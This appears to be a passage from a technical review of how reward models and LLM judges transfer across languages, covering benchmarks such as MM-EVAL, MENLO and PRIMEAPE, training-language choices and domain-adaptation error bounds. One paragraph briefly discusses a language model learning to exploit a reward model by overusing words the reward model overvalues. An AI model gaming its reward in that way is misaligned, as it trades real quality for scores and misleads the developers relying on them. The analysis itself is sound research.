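Another part of *MM-EVAL* compares a model's scores for the same content in 122 languages. It uses 50 items per language from a collection of human-translated reading tests. A good answer is a passage with its matching question and answer options, and a bad one mixes these from different items. For each language, let ΔS be the average score of the good answers minus that of the bad ones. The Language Consistency Index divides each language's ΔS by the largest ΔS, then averages over languages. If ΔS is 4 in English, 3 in Korean and 1 in Amharic, the index for these three languages is (1 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.67.

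Commercial judges scored near or above 0.8, while open judges and reward models rarely exceeded 0.6. In languages with less web text, good answers received lower scores and bad answers higher ones. For example, the open judge Prometheus 2 gave a good answer 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where it wrongly said the question didn't match the passage. It gave a jumbled answer 1 in English and 5 in Amharic.

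This differs from the general rise in scores that Zhou and colleagues found on M-RewardBench. The two studies used different models, languages and answers, and few of the worse answers in M-RewardBench are as obviously bad as a jumbled reading test. Zhou and colleagues also found leniency in two larger judges. On safety questions, GPT-4.1-mini's average marks differed between languages by up to 0.63 points on a five-point scale, and Qwen3-32B's by up to 1.28. Both models gave their highest average marks in Hindi and their lowest in English.

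The link Zhou and colleagues found between uncertainty and higher scores did not hold when they compared chat answers within a single language. In that comparison, answers that were harder for a model to predict tended to get lower scores.

Correcting each language's scores by a constant reduced the differences in acceptance rates by 61 per cent on average. Differences remain because the spread of scores also varies by language, and because some answers gain or lose more than others in a given language. The second effect accounted for 18.8 per cent of the variance in the centred scores.

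Only the last effect changes pairwise accuracy, since halving every score difference does not change which answer ranks higher. But smaller differences raise the error in the bounds that use Bradley–Terry probabilities. If the correct answer's lead shrinks from 2 points to 1, the probability assigned to the wrong answer rises from 12 to 27 per cent, even though the correct answer still ranks higher. Neither study compared readers' preferences, so the models' leniency in Hindi is not evidence that Hindi speakers are easier to please.

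### Human ratings in 47 language varieties

For MENLO, Whitehouse and colleagues recruited native speakers from the region of each language variety, who translated English templates and filled in local details. One template is a question about how to ask politely for a second helping at a family gathering in a particular country. Language models including GPT-4o then wrote two answers to each prompt, and at least three annotators rated both from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, local tone or local facts. Therefore, only the prompts are adapted from English, not the answers or labels.

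Annotators agreed closely, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Alpha was lowest in Czech, Russian and European Spanish (0.79) and highest in Gujarati and Swahili (0.85), so agreement was no lower in languages with little web text.

This consistency required clearer prompts and more detailed criteria. In a pilot on local tone, the researchers could not agree reliably even among themselves. After they revised the prompts and criteria, the share of rating pairs within one point of each other rose from 75 to 84 per cent in the five pilot languages. Detailed criteria reduce noise, but they also limit how far annotators can follow their own tastes. Korean annotators still decide what level of formality suits a Korean workplace, but an annotator who dislikes chatty answers has to reward conversational language because the criteria for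 an engaging tone require it. MENLO therefore probably understates how much preferences differ between languages.

Liu and colleagues removed the pairs with equal ratings and tested three judges on the remaining 5,166. The table shows how often each judge chose the answer with the higher human rating.

| Language variety | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US English | 66.3% | 68.5% | 69.6% |
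| German | 56.4% | 58.3% | 60.3% |
| Russian | 55.1% | 60.7% | 63.6% |
| Swahili | 76.8% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Korean | 81.6% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| Turkish | 86.1% | 83.6% | 78.5% |
| Average of all 47 | 74.6% | 74.7% | 72.0% |

GPT-6.1 did well on the translated exam questions in every language, so its difficulty with MENLO must lie mainly in predicting human ratings. Predicting them is no easier in US English than elsewhere, so much of the error is already present in the source language and belongs in the bound's source error term rather than the shift terms.

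The differences between varieties are large, even allowing for a margin of roughly eight points on each figure, but they don't correspond to the amount of web text in each. All three judges did much better in Korean than in Russian. Annotators agreed slightly less in Russian (alpha of 0.79, compared with 0.83 in Korean), but that difference seems too small to explain a gap of about 20 points. The two answers may have been closer in quality in Russian, or the judges' standards may have differed more from the annotators', but the accuracies alone aren't enough to tell which.

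Whitehouse and colleagues reported much lower accuracies, between 50 and 59 per cent, when they tested judges on pairs of answers. Judges have not necessarily improved by 15 points since then, because the earlier test kept the ties, which make up nearly a fifth of the pairs, and required the judge to predict a win, a loss or a tie. It also inferred each preference from two separate grades. The 75 per cent on MENLO is also not comparable with the 76 per cent of the best model on *MM-EVAL* or the 90 per cent that recent models reach on M-RewardBench, because the tests differ in their questions, the closeness of the answers and the reliability of the labels. The differences between these scores therefore do not measure a loss in transfer.

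Ratings by native speakers also showed that an automated judge can overstate the gains from training. Whitehouse and colleagues used one of their own judges as a reward model to train a small Qwen model. In ten languages, a second judge rated the trained model's answers 0.86 points higher than the original model's, but human raters saw a gain of only 0.36 points. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that automated judges give high scores to a caricature of native style.

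### The same instructions in seven languages

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) took 125 English instructions, translated 20 of them by hand into French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba, and collected new answers and judgments in each language. Five language models answered each instruction. Annotators then compared the answers two at a time for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, with a written reason for each choice. They could also declare a tie. This produced 2,205 comparisons, 963 of them not in English.

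Of the twelve judges tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, averaging 68.8 per cent across languages and criteria. A baseline that always gave the most common verdict for each language and criterion would have scored 66.0 per cent, because so many comparisons were ties, including 94.6 per cent of those on safety. Macro-F1, which gives wins, losses and ties equal weight, separates the two better, with 49.4 for Gemini and 28.3 for the baseline.

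The share of ties varied widely between languages. On overall quality, annotators called a tie in 2.0 per cent of the Hindi comparisons and 33.5 per cent of the Urdu ones. On naturalness, the share ranged from 2.5 per cent in Hindi to 95.1 per cent in French. Randomly ordered pairs have the same label proportions in every language only if ties are impossible, so the lower bound under label shift applies again.

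These differences need not reflect different preferences. Ties made up 98.8 per cent of the Spanish comparisons on truthfulness but 28.0 per cent of the Yoruba ones. The most likely reason is that the models made more factual mistakes in Yoruba, so one answer was more often clearly worse. This is a change in the input distribution. The French result could mean that all the French answers sounded natural, or that a French annotator was reluctant to choose. Only 15 annotators covered the seven languages, and each comparison had one annotator and a reviewer, so Mikhailov and colleagues could not measure disagreement.

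Judges agreed with annotators most in Hindi, where the median macro-F1 was 56.2, compared with 35.4 to 44.5 in the other languages. But judges declare ties much less often than people do, and Hindi annotators rarely declared ties on naturalness or overall quality. The high Hindi score may therefore reflect the annotators' habits more than the judges' command of Hindi. Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing the gaps to language alone, since the English part also has more instructions and older answers.

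The judges also made many of the same mistakes. Cohen's κ, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.46 among the five best judges but only 0.28 between them and people. On 8.9 per cent of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one, most often a tie. Tests that use a strong model's verdicts as labels, as Laskar and colleagues did with GPT-5 for their chart questions, should therefore be treated with caution. If the models share a preference that Korean readers don't, such a test will mark verdicts that follow that preference as correct.

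### Do speakers of different languages prefer different answers?

To separate a difference in preference from annotator noise, several readers from each group have to judge the same pairs. For a given pair, let k be the share of Korean readers who prefer the first answer and a the share of American readers who do. Two randomly chosen Korean readers agree with probability k² + (1 − k)², and two American readers with probability a² + (1 − a)². A Korean and an American agree with probability ka + (1 − k)(1 − a). Subtracting this from the average of the first two gives, by a short calculation,

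agreement within groups − agreement between groups = (k − a)².

If both groups are equally divided over a pair, the two kinds of agreement are equally low, so their difference is zero. Disagreement within a group therefore does not look like a difference between groups.

Suppose two readers from the same group agree on 75 per cent of pairs on average, and two from different groups agree on 71 per cent. The mean of (k − a)² is then 0.04. The bound by Zhao and colleagues uses the mean of |k − a|, which must lie between 0.04 and √0.04 = 0.20. The term in the bound could therefore be substantial even though the gap in agreement is only four points.

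This calculation explains why existing data give only partial answers. PRIMEAPE has one annotator per pair. MENLO has at least three, but they all come from the same language variety. Native speakers checked some of the M-RewardBench labels, but no group of English speakers judged the same pairs again for comparison.

The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* comes closer, with at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts. Its answers were written by language models and deliberately varied, because ordinary answers to the same prompt had proved too similar for people's choices to reveal much about their tastes. The same problem affects any estimate of the gap. If both drafts of the message to one's boss are formal, Korean and American readers may choose the same one, even though they would have disagreed about a casual draft.

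Some preferences seem to be widely shared. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), speakers of 14 languages read summaries of five stories in their own language and chose between two morals for each. They consistently preferred morals written by a language model to those written by people, even when the human author came from their own culture. A reward model with the same preference would transfer well on this task. But the study compares two kinds of author, so it can't rule out disagreements over formality, directness or values.

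*PLURAL* (2026) focuses on values and collects preferences by country. It has roughly 18,000 examples each for India and Brazil, while the *Cultivating Pluralism* dataset has about 54,000 for India and 33,000 for Brazil. Country-specific add-ons to a language model did better when they were trained on *PLURAL*, even though it has fewer examples, so the content of the examples must matter. However, both datasets come from the same countries, so the improvement doesn't measure how far Indian and Brazilian preferences differ from American ones.

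Even a study with enough readers in both groups would have to check the translations. If Korean readers reject an answer that Americans like, the translation may be worse than the original. Bilingual readers could judge both versions. If their choices change with the language, that would suggest a problem with the translation or different expectations in the two languages. If their choices stay the same but differ from those of American readers, a difference in preference is more likely. None of these datasets includes this comparison for Korean and English, so the 6 per cent in the examples remains an assumption.

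## Which reward models transfer best, and why?

A developer who needs a reward model for Korean has to choose a training language, a base model and a way of computing the score. In the most direct test available, training on the original English comparisons usually worked better than training on translations of them, even though Korean training data would be more like the Korean test inputs.

### English or the target language?

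Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, machine-translated about 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. For each of the five language versions, they trained two classifier reward models, one from Llama-3.2-3B and one from Qwen2.5-3B, both small multilingual models. All ten reward models therefore learned the same preferences about the same answers. They tested the models on their own translation of RewardBench. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

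| Test language | Llama, trained in that language | Llama, trained in English | Qwen, trained in that language | Qwen, trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

English-trained models were more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 4.0 points on average. Most of this advantage came from the Reasoning category, where English training gave the Llama model an advantage of 12.9 points in Korean and 26.7 in Chinese. Without Reasoning, the average advantage shrinks to about 1.5 points, and in Chinese it disappears. On ordinary Chinese chat, the English-trained models were less accurate than the Chinese-trained ones, by 14.0 points for Llama and 11.1 for Qwen.

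The advantage also shrank with a larger base model. With Qwen2.5-7B, English training was ahead by about one point in Italian, Korean and Chinese, and behind by one in Spanish. The 7B reward model trained on Spanish had the highest average over the four languages, with 77.0 per cent against 76.0 for English.

These results are consistent with the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which adds the divergence to the source error. The English-trained Llama model misranked 10.0 per cent of the English test pairs and 29.8 per cent of the Chinese ones. But the Chinese-trained model misranked 34.4 per cent of the Chinese pairs, even though it was tested in the language it was trained on. Its source error was so high that a smaller divergence could not make up for it.

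The Chinese-trained model did much better in English, misranking only 19.0 per cent. All twelve reward models trained on translations, including the 7B ones, were more accurate on the English test than on the test in their own training language, so the mismatch between training and test language can't be the main source of their errors. The base models may understand English better, or the translations may have damaged the test. GPT-4o lost about 10 points on average across these four languages, while no generative model lost more than 6 on M-RewardBench, so poor translation is probably part of the reason. Poor translation would also have damaged the translated training data, but not the English originals.

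DIAL's cross-lingual test gave the opposite result, with translated labels beating English ones by about four points. However, DIAL drew its training and test pairs from the same forums and used a different base model, so the two experiments differ in more than the training language.

### Do the best models make languages more alike?

Hong and colleagues attribute the advantage of English to how training changes the base model's representations. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and put the five hidden states in a matrix. They then divided the matrix's largest singular value by the sum of all five singular values. This ratio is 1 if the hidden states all point in the same direction and 0.2 if they are perpendicular and equally long.

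English training changed the share least from its value in the base model. Korean training raised it most, making the five languages most alike. The Korean-trained Qwen 3B model also had the lowest average accuracy on the four translated tests, 70.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent for the English-trained model. Hong and colleagues conclude that a reward model should preserve the representations of its multilingual base model, because these already encode differences between languages and tasks.

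This is hard to reconcile with the view that bringing languages closer is enough for transfer. It fits the counterexamples better, since an encoder can reduce the distance between languages by discarding what distinguishes good answers from bad ones. But Hong and colleagues did not measure whether that happened. Their statistic compares versions of one passage and involves no preferences. They also did not change the representations while holding everything else fixed, so poor translations could have caused both the more uniform representations and the lower accuracy. They do not report the statistic for the 7B models, where Spanish training did best.

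### Two ways to compute a score

Razin and colleagues compared classifier reward models, which read the score from a hidden state, with implicit ones, which compute it from token probabilities. Their theory follows a single training step on one pair. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the representations of the preferred and rejected answers, and assume that training changes only the weights that turn a representation into a score. In a classifier, the score of any other answer, with representation h, then changes by

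Δr = η · g · ⟨h, h⁺ − h⁻⟩,

where η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The answer's wording affects the change only through h.

The formula also shows when an English comparison helps with a Korean one. If a good and a bad Korean answer have representations k⁺ and k⁻, subtracting their two changes shows that the gap between their scores grows by

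η · g · ⟨k⁺ − k⁻, h⁺ − h⁻⟩.

The step helps if the direction from bad to good is similar in both languages. Their representations can still differ by a constant vector, because the subtraction cancels it. Checking the direction for Korean requires Korean labels.

In an implicit reward model, the change also depends on the particular tokens. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the preferred answer and lowers the probability of others that could appear in the same place, including synonyms. If the preferred answer contains "sure", the score of an equivalent answer with "certainly" may fall.

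Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-token answers, with fixed representations and training data that both types of model can fit perfectly. On pairs of tokens that did not occur as answers in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50 per cent, because the output weights for those tokens never change and their scores remain tied. The classifier's guarantee depends on the linear rule that separates the training pairs by the widest margin. The classifier eventually ranks correctly every pair that this rule ranks correctly, but the rule could still be wrong on every Korean pair.

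In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained classifiers and implicit reward models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four fixed phrasings of each. Both types were perfect on those phrasings. On new ones, the classifiers remained perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time. This is far below the 50 per cent in the theorem and suggests that training had lowered the scores of the synonyms.

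They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In their test, recognition did not depend on the ability to generate. An implicit model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start) with 99.3 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the classifier, but did not write any correct ones.

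### Is a new language harder than a new subject?

In their main experiments, Razin and colleagues trained reward models of both types from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some on 2,000 general chat comparisons and others on 1,000 mathematics comparisons. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat test answers or translated them into French and Spanish, while the prompts stayed the same. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on tests of 200 pairs each.

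| Test | Classifier, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Classifier, trained on maths | Implicit, trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, original | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Chat, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Chat, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH (maths) | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
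| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Among the models trained on chat, the classifiers were more accurate than the implicit models on every version of the chat test, but translation into French lowered their accuracy by 10.7 points, compared with 3.0 for the implicit models. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both types by about 6.5 points. Razin and colleagues think that dependence on particular words also explains the implicit models' low accuracy on the original test, since new answers always use some new words. If so, much of the damage from this dependence was already present in the original test scores. But that is an inference, and these results don't show that classifiers are more robust to a change of language. On M-RewardBench, both types lost more than 8 points on average.

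The clearest evidence for the theory comes from mathematics. RewardMATH and the mathematics part of RewardBench cover the same subject in different styles. A classifier trained on RewardMATH was almost perfect on the RewardBench problems, while the implicit model did little better than guessing.

Keeping the test fixed and changing the training data helps separate the effect of subject from that of language. On the original chat test, a classifier trained on mathematics scored 26.5 points lower than one trained on chat, more than twice the loss from translating the answers into French. On RewardMATH, training on chat instead of mathematics lowered the score by 37.7 points. The comparison is rough because the two training sets differ in size, and French and Spanish are close to English. However, it agrees with Son and colleagues' results on Korean exam questions, where harder questions lowered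 accuracy far more than a change of language.

Implicit models did as well as classifiers or better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code, and the reason is still unknown. Both types receive the same input texts, so a divergence computed from the text alone would predict the same loss for each. The divergence D depends on the model class, so it can differ between them, but Razin and colleagues did not estimate it.

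### Training on many languages

A developer can train on many languages at once instead of relying on transfer from English. *mR3* trains generative reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages, selected from a pool of more than 3 million. A large teacher model wrote the reasoning and verdict for each example with three combinations of English and the target language. The final set includes only examples that the teacher judged correctly in all three, and excludes those that a smaller model solved every time.

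The table compares the results with those of the original Qwen3 models and of R3, an earlier family of reward models trained only on English. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | *MM-EVAL* | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.0 | 84.5 | 80.1 | 68.8 |
| R3, 4B | 87.5 | 84.6 | 79.4 | 70.8 |
| mR3, 4B | 89.7 | 87.6 | 82.6 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.7 | 88.5 | 84.3 | 73.2 |
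| R3, 14B | 91.0 | 88.1 | 84.0 | 72.7 |
| mR3, 14B | 90.8 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 74.1 |

English-only training improved the 14B model in English but slightly lowered its accuracy on the three other tests. Its gap between English and translated comparisons grew from 1.3 to 2.9 points, whereas with multilingual training the gap was 1.6. This supports training on several languages, but R3 used at most 14,000 examples, so the comparison does not separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data.

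Part of the gain was a general improvement in judging. The 4B model gained 3.1 points on translated comparisons and 1.7 on English ones, so roughly half of its improvement on translations was not specific to other languages. The 14B model gained slightly more on English comparisons than on translated ones.

Even after multilingual training, the models were most accurate when they received their instructions and reasoned in English. But training improved accuracy most when they reasoned in the target language, making them more accurate than the original models had been when reasoning in English. Native speakers rated the trained models' target-language reasoning 2.8 out of 3 for factual correctness, compared with 2.1 for the original Qwen3-14B.

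Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, tested multilingual training on mathematics for process reward models, which score every step of a solution, not just the whole. They translated English training data into six languages, then trained a separate model on each of the seven languages and another on all seven together. For each of 500 problems, a language model then wrote 64 solutions, and the reward model picked the one with the highest average step score.

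When a Llama model wrote the solutions, a reward model trained on all seven languages led to correct answers on 44.8 per cent of problems, averaged over those languages. Training only on English led to 43.6 per cent, and training only on the test language led to 43.3 per cent. When two other models wrote the solutions, the multilingual reward model's lead over the English-only one was 0.7 points with one and zero with the other. In four languages absent from the training data, its lead ranged from 0.1 to 1.8 points.

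These gains are small, and they come from mathematics, where readers' preferences play no part. The percentages also depend on how often the language model writes a correct solution. With the Llama model, 28.4 per cent of Swahili problems ended in a correct answer, compared with 51.0 per cent in English, but most of that gap could come from Llama rather than the reward model.

When Wang and colleagues kept the total amount of training data fixed, average performance rose up to five languages and then stopped rising, which they attribute to having fewer examples per language. In a separate test, even 1 per cent English data helped noticeably, especially in the unseen languages. Performance declined slightly once English exceeded half the data, though 70 per cent English was still better than English alone. This pattern fits the bound for mixed training data, but the best mix depends on D and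 λ, which Wang and colleagues did not measure.

### Learning from disagreement between languages

A judge can also use several languages without further training. In Fu and Lu (2026), *When Languages Disagree*, a language model decides whether a single answer is correct, translates the question and answer into other languages, and judges each version separately. If the verdicts conflict, the model receives all of them with their reasons and judges again, for up to three rounds. The process stops when more than 80 per cent of language pairs agree. With four languages, one dissenting verdict puts three of the six pairs in disagreement, so all four verdicts must agree.

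The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on five of the six benchmarks. Every method scored close to 50 per cent on the sixth. The third column gives results when the judge reviewed its verdict without using other languages.

| Benchmark | Single verdict | Majority vote across languages | Review in one language | Review across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (causes and effects) | 58.6 | 49.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
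| Wino-X (ambiguous pronouns) | 67.0 | 50.4 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 78.8 |
| Belebele (reading) | 62.5 | 63.7 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| MMLU-ProX (knowledge) | 56.2 | 57.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 |

Reviewing across languages gained 1.4 to 6.0 points over a single verdict. On most benchmarks, reviewing in only one language achieved about a third to a half of this gain. The other languages added the remaining 0.5 to 4.2 points. Stronger judges also improved, with GPT-4.1 rising from 82.8 to 85.4 per cent on XCOPA and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.5 to 88.6.

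Fu and Lu argue that different languages give the judge complementary information. They show that the judge is more likely to reach a correct verdict at least once across several languages than across several attempts in the same language. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the verdicts are binary, so four coin flips would include a correct verdict 94 per cent of the time. The comparison with one-language review is better evidence. Verdicts also changed about three times as often when the languages had disagreed, which suggests that disagreement prompts the judge to reconsider.

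Accuracy peaked after three rounds, but agreement between languages kept rising through the fifth, so a developer who tracked only agreement would have continued for too long. The translation-based bound has separate terms for the share of verdicts that change between languages and the judge's error on the translations. The later rounds reduced the first and apparently increased the second.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better chatbot?

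In *Reuse Your Rewards*, an early study of transfer, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) went beyond accuracy and tested how well reward models improve language models. They trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in six languages and on chat comparisons in three. They then used each one to improve a language model in a different language, either by reinforcement learning or by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The ratings came from the original languages, so they could reflect differences in readers' standards that translated labels could not.

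Transfer usually helped. In the best cases, people preferred the improved model's answers to the original model's more than 70 per cent of the time. A reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one from the target language. Choosing among several summaries with a transferred reward model gave an average win rate of 58.8 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent with one trained on translated ratings.

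Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained in another language is harder to exploit. If a Spanish reward model overvalues certain Spanish words, a Spanish language model could learn to overuse them, whereas the words an English reward model overvalues would seldom appear in Spanish answers. In partial support, they found that word counts predicted a reward model's scores only slightly better in its own language (R² of 0.65) than in other languages (0.63). This explanation can't account for the higher accuracy of English-trained models in the later study by Hong and colleagues, because no language model was exploiting the scores in that study.

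Accuracy on the target language barely predicted which reward model would help most. For each target language, Wu and colleagues ranked the source languages by the reward model's accuracy and then by the improved language model's win rate. For summaries, the average Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.1, so the more accurate of two reward models also produced the better language model only about 55 per cent of the time. Similarity between languages and the amount of pretraining text didn't explain the results either.

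One reason may be that the accuracies were all modest and close to the rate at which people agree, so small errors could easily change the ranking. Another is that the accuracy test used existing answers, while the reward model was used to choose among new answers from one language model. The four-answer counterexample shows how much this change in the pairs being compared can matter. The size of the score differences may also contribute. Razin and colleagues found larger differences in classifiers than in implicit models, and they cite earlier proofs that very small differences slow reinforcement learning.

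Later results are mixed. Hong and colleagues used their reward models to choose training answers for Qwen2.5-7B in four languages. The English-trained reward models led to win rates at least as high as the target-language ones did, and the two tied in Chinese. Yet the English-trained models had been at least 11 points less accurate than the Chinese-trained ones on ordinary Chinese chat pairs.

*mR3* compares its 14B model with Nemotron-Multilingual-49B as a source of preferences for training a larger Qwen model. The two reward models are almost equally accurate on M-RewardBench, but Nemotron scores about 10 points lower on *MM-EVAL*. The table shows the trained model's results in per cent.

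| Source of preferences | Chat win rate, 23 languages | Knowledge questions, 44 languages | Competition maths, 55 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.1 | 65.0 | 60.8 |
| Nemotron | 47.0 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| mR3 | 45.2 | 68.8 | 65.9 |

The reward model with the lower *MM-EVAL* score led to better results in chat but worse results in mathematics. This fits the earlier finding that *MM-EVAL* scores predict how well reward models choose between solutions to mathematics problems. Accuracy may therefore be a useful guide when the test resembles the intended task, but two reward models are too few to establish this.

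## Can the bounds predict the loss for a particular language?

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues can be tried out on published test results. Under this bound, the target error is at most the source error plus the divergence D plus the joint error λ. The LLM judge GPT-OSS-120B misranks 9.7 per cent of the English pairs in RewardBench and 10.9 per cent of their translations. These error rates add up to 0.206, so λ is at most 0.206 for any model class that contains this judge. Even if D were zero, the bound would only limit the error on the translations to 0.097 + 0.206 = 0.303, which is an accuracy of at least about 70 per cent. The judge's actual accuracy on the translations is 89 per cent, about one point lower than in English, while the bound allows a drop of more than 20 points.

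D is probably far from zero. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) used linear classifiers to identify the language of a text from the internal states of six multilingual models. Accuracy exceeded 90 per cent at every layer after the first. If a classifier for English and Korean has an error rate e below 10 per cent, the estimate of D, 1 − 2e, is above 0.8. Adding 0.303 gives a bound above 1.1. No error can exceed 1, so the bound would hold even for a reward model that ranked every Korean pair wrongly.

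This estimate suits some model classes better than others. D may well be close to 1 when training can change the whole network, but it can be much smaller when training changes only the weights of the scoring component. If every Korean representation equals its English counterpart plus a constant vector, that vector cancels out of every comparison. Any two reward models in this class then disagree equally often in both languages, so D is 0 even though a classifier can identify the language of every answer.

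A developer could instead train the language classifier on the difference between the representations of the two answers in each pair. The classifier would have to be nonlinear, because randomly ordered differences average to zero in both languages. The samples from the two languages also need to match in content. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) warns that methods for reading a language from internal states may pick up script, tokenization (how the model splits text into pieces) or subject matter. For example, a classifier trained to tell English cooking questions from Korean legal ones partly measures the difference between cooking and law.

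### Limiting the disagreement to plausible critics

D takes the maximum over all pairs of models, but a developer usually wants to know about one model. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, keep that model fixed and train a second one, the critic, to agree with it on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The critic stands in for the unknown labelling rule. They argue that if no simple critic can match the model's verdicts in English while disagreeing much with them in Korean, the true rule probably doesn't disagree much with them in Korean either.

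Write Δ for the critic's disagreement with the reward model h on target inputs minus its disagreement on source inputs. With n_S labelled source inputs and n_T unlabelled target inputs, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ),

where ε_S(h) and Δ are now measured on the samples and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Suppose a reward model misranks 15 per cent of English pairs, and the best critic disagrees with it on 3 per cent of English pairs and 20 per cent of Korean ones. Δ is then 0.17. With 3,000 pairs in each language and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.05, so the Korean error is at most 0.37 and accuracy is at least 63 per cent. This is a loose limit, but it does exclude the worst cases.

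The formula contains no λ because it instead assumes that the true labelling rule does not produce a larger Δ than the critic does. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. In the example, it means assuming that the reward model loses at most 17 points in Korean. That would be a safe guess for most recent models on translated tests, but the decision model Jev lost 18.7 points in Yoruba. As with λ, checking whether the assumption holds requires target labels.

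Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 collections of images. The table compares two versions of it with an earlier estimate based on the model's confidence, which was the most accurate of four on ordinary models. "Held" is the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the predicted error, and "miss" is the average difference between the two in percentage points. Domain-adversarial training makes source and target representations hard to tell apart, as DIAL does for reward models.

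| Method | Held, ordinary training | Miss | Held, domain-adversarial training | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic uses the full representation | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic uses only the model's outputs | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| Estimate from confidence | 30.0% | 6.7 | 18.3% | 8.4 |

The confidence-based estimate came closest on ordinary models but was too optimistic in most cases. The critics gave much safer limits, but these missed by more than most of the losses that reward models show in translation. The version that uses only the outputs would help little with reward models, because an image classifier has one output for each class, whereas a classifier reward model reduces a pair to a single score difference, which leaves a critic almost nothing to vary. The miss of 28 points is therefore the more realistic guide for reward models.

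Domain-adversarial training weakens the method because it removes the differences that a critic would use. Δ is then small whether or not the model ranks target inputs correctly, so developers who train a reward model with DIAL have particular reason to distrust a small Δ.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in how Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic. With more than two possible labels, the training objective can miss the critic with the largest disagreement, which makes the bound look tighter than it is. The objective is sound with only two labels, as for answer pairs. But in the paper's tests on images, the bounds failed more often than δ allowed when δ was small, even with a corrected objective.

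### Does distance predict accuracy?

A divergence that gives no useful guarantee could still predict which languages will have large losses. The evidence from domain shifts is mixed. *Domain Divergences* (2020) compared 12 measures with the losses in 130 adaptation scenarios, covering part-of-speech tagging, named-entity recognition and sentiment analysis, and described even the traditional measures as reliable indicators. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) used the Jensen–Shannon divergence on seven tasks. For models trained on each task, the divergence's correlation with the loss was 0.43 and 0.53 on two tasks and between −0.02 and 0.09 on the other five.

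A language classifier is even less promising as a predictor across languages. If it is nearly perfect for every language, its error rate hardly varies, so that rate can't explain why Jev did well in Albanian and badly in Yoruba. Researchers have therefore mostly used other measures. *Mitigating the Linguistic Gap with Phonemic Representations for Robust Cross-lingual Transfer* (2024) cites the theory of Ben-David and colleagues as a reason to write all languages in a phonetic alphabet. In place of the divergence, it measures how similar the representations are and how far apart the outputs are.

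Grammar is another candidate. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the internal states of a multilingual model to recognise errors in subject–verb agreement. Each classifier was trained on one of 17 languages and tested on the other 16. Across the 272 pairs, accuracy fell as the syntactic distance between the languages grew, with a correlation of −0.66 (43 per cent of the variance). However, classifiers trained on languages far from the others were also less accurate in their own language, and four of the 17 classifiers did no better than chance in their own language. Part of the correlation therefore reflects error in the source language rather than the change of language.

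A linguistic distance that predicts transfer on one task may also fail on another. *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer Learning with Multiple Source and Target Languages* (2024) tested two kinds of information extraction. Several linguistic distances had correlations above 0.7 with transfer on one task or the other, but none did on both.

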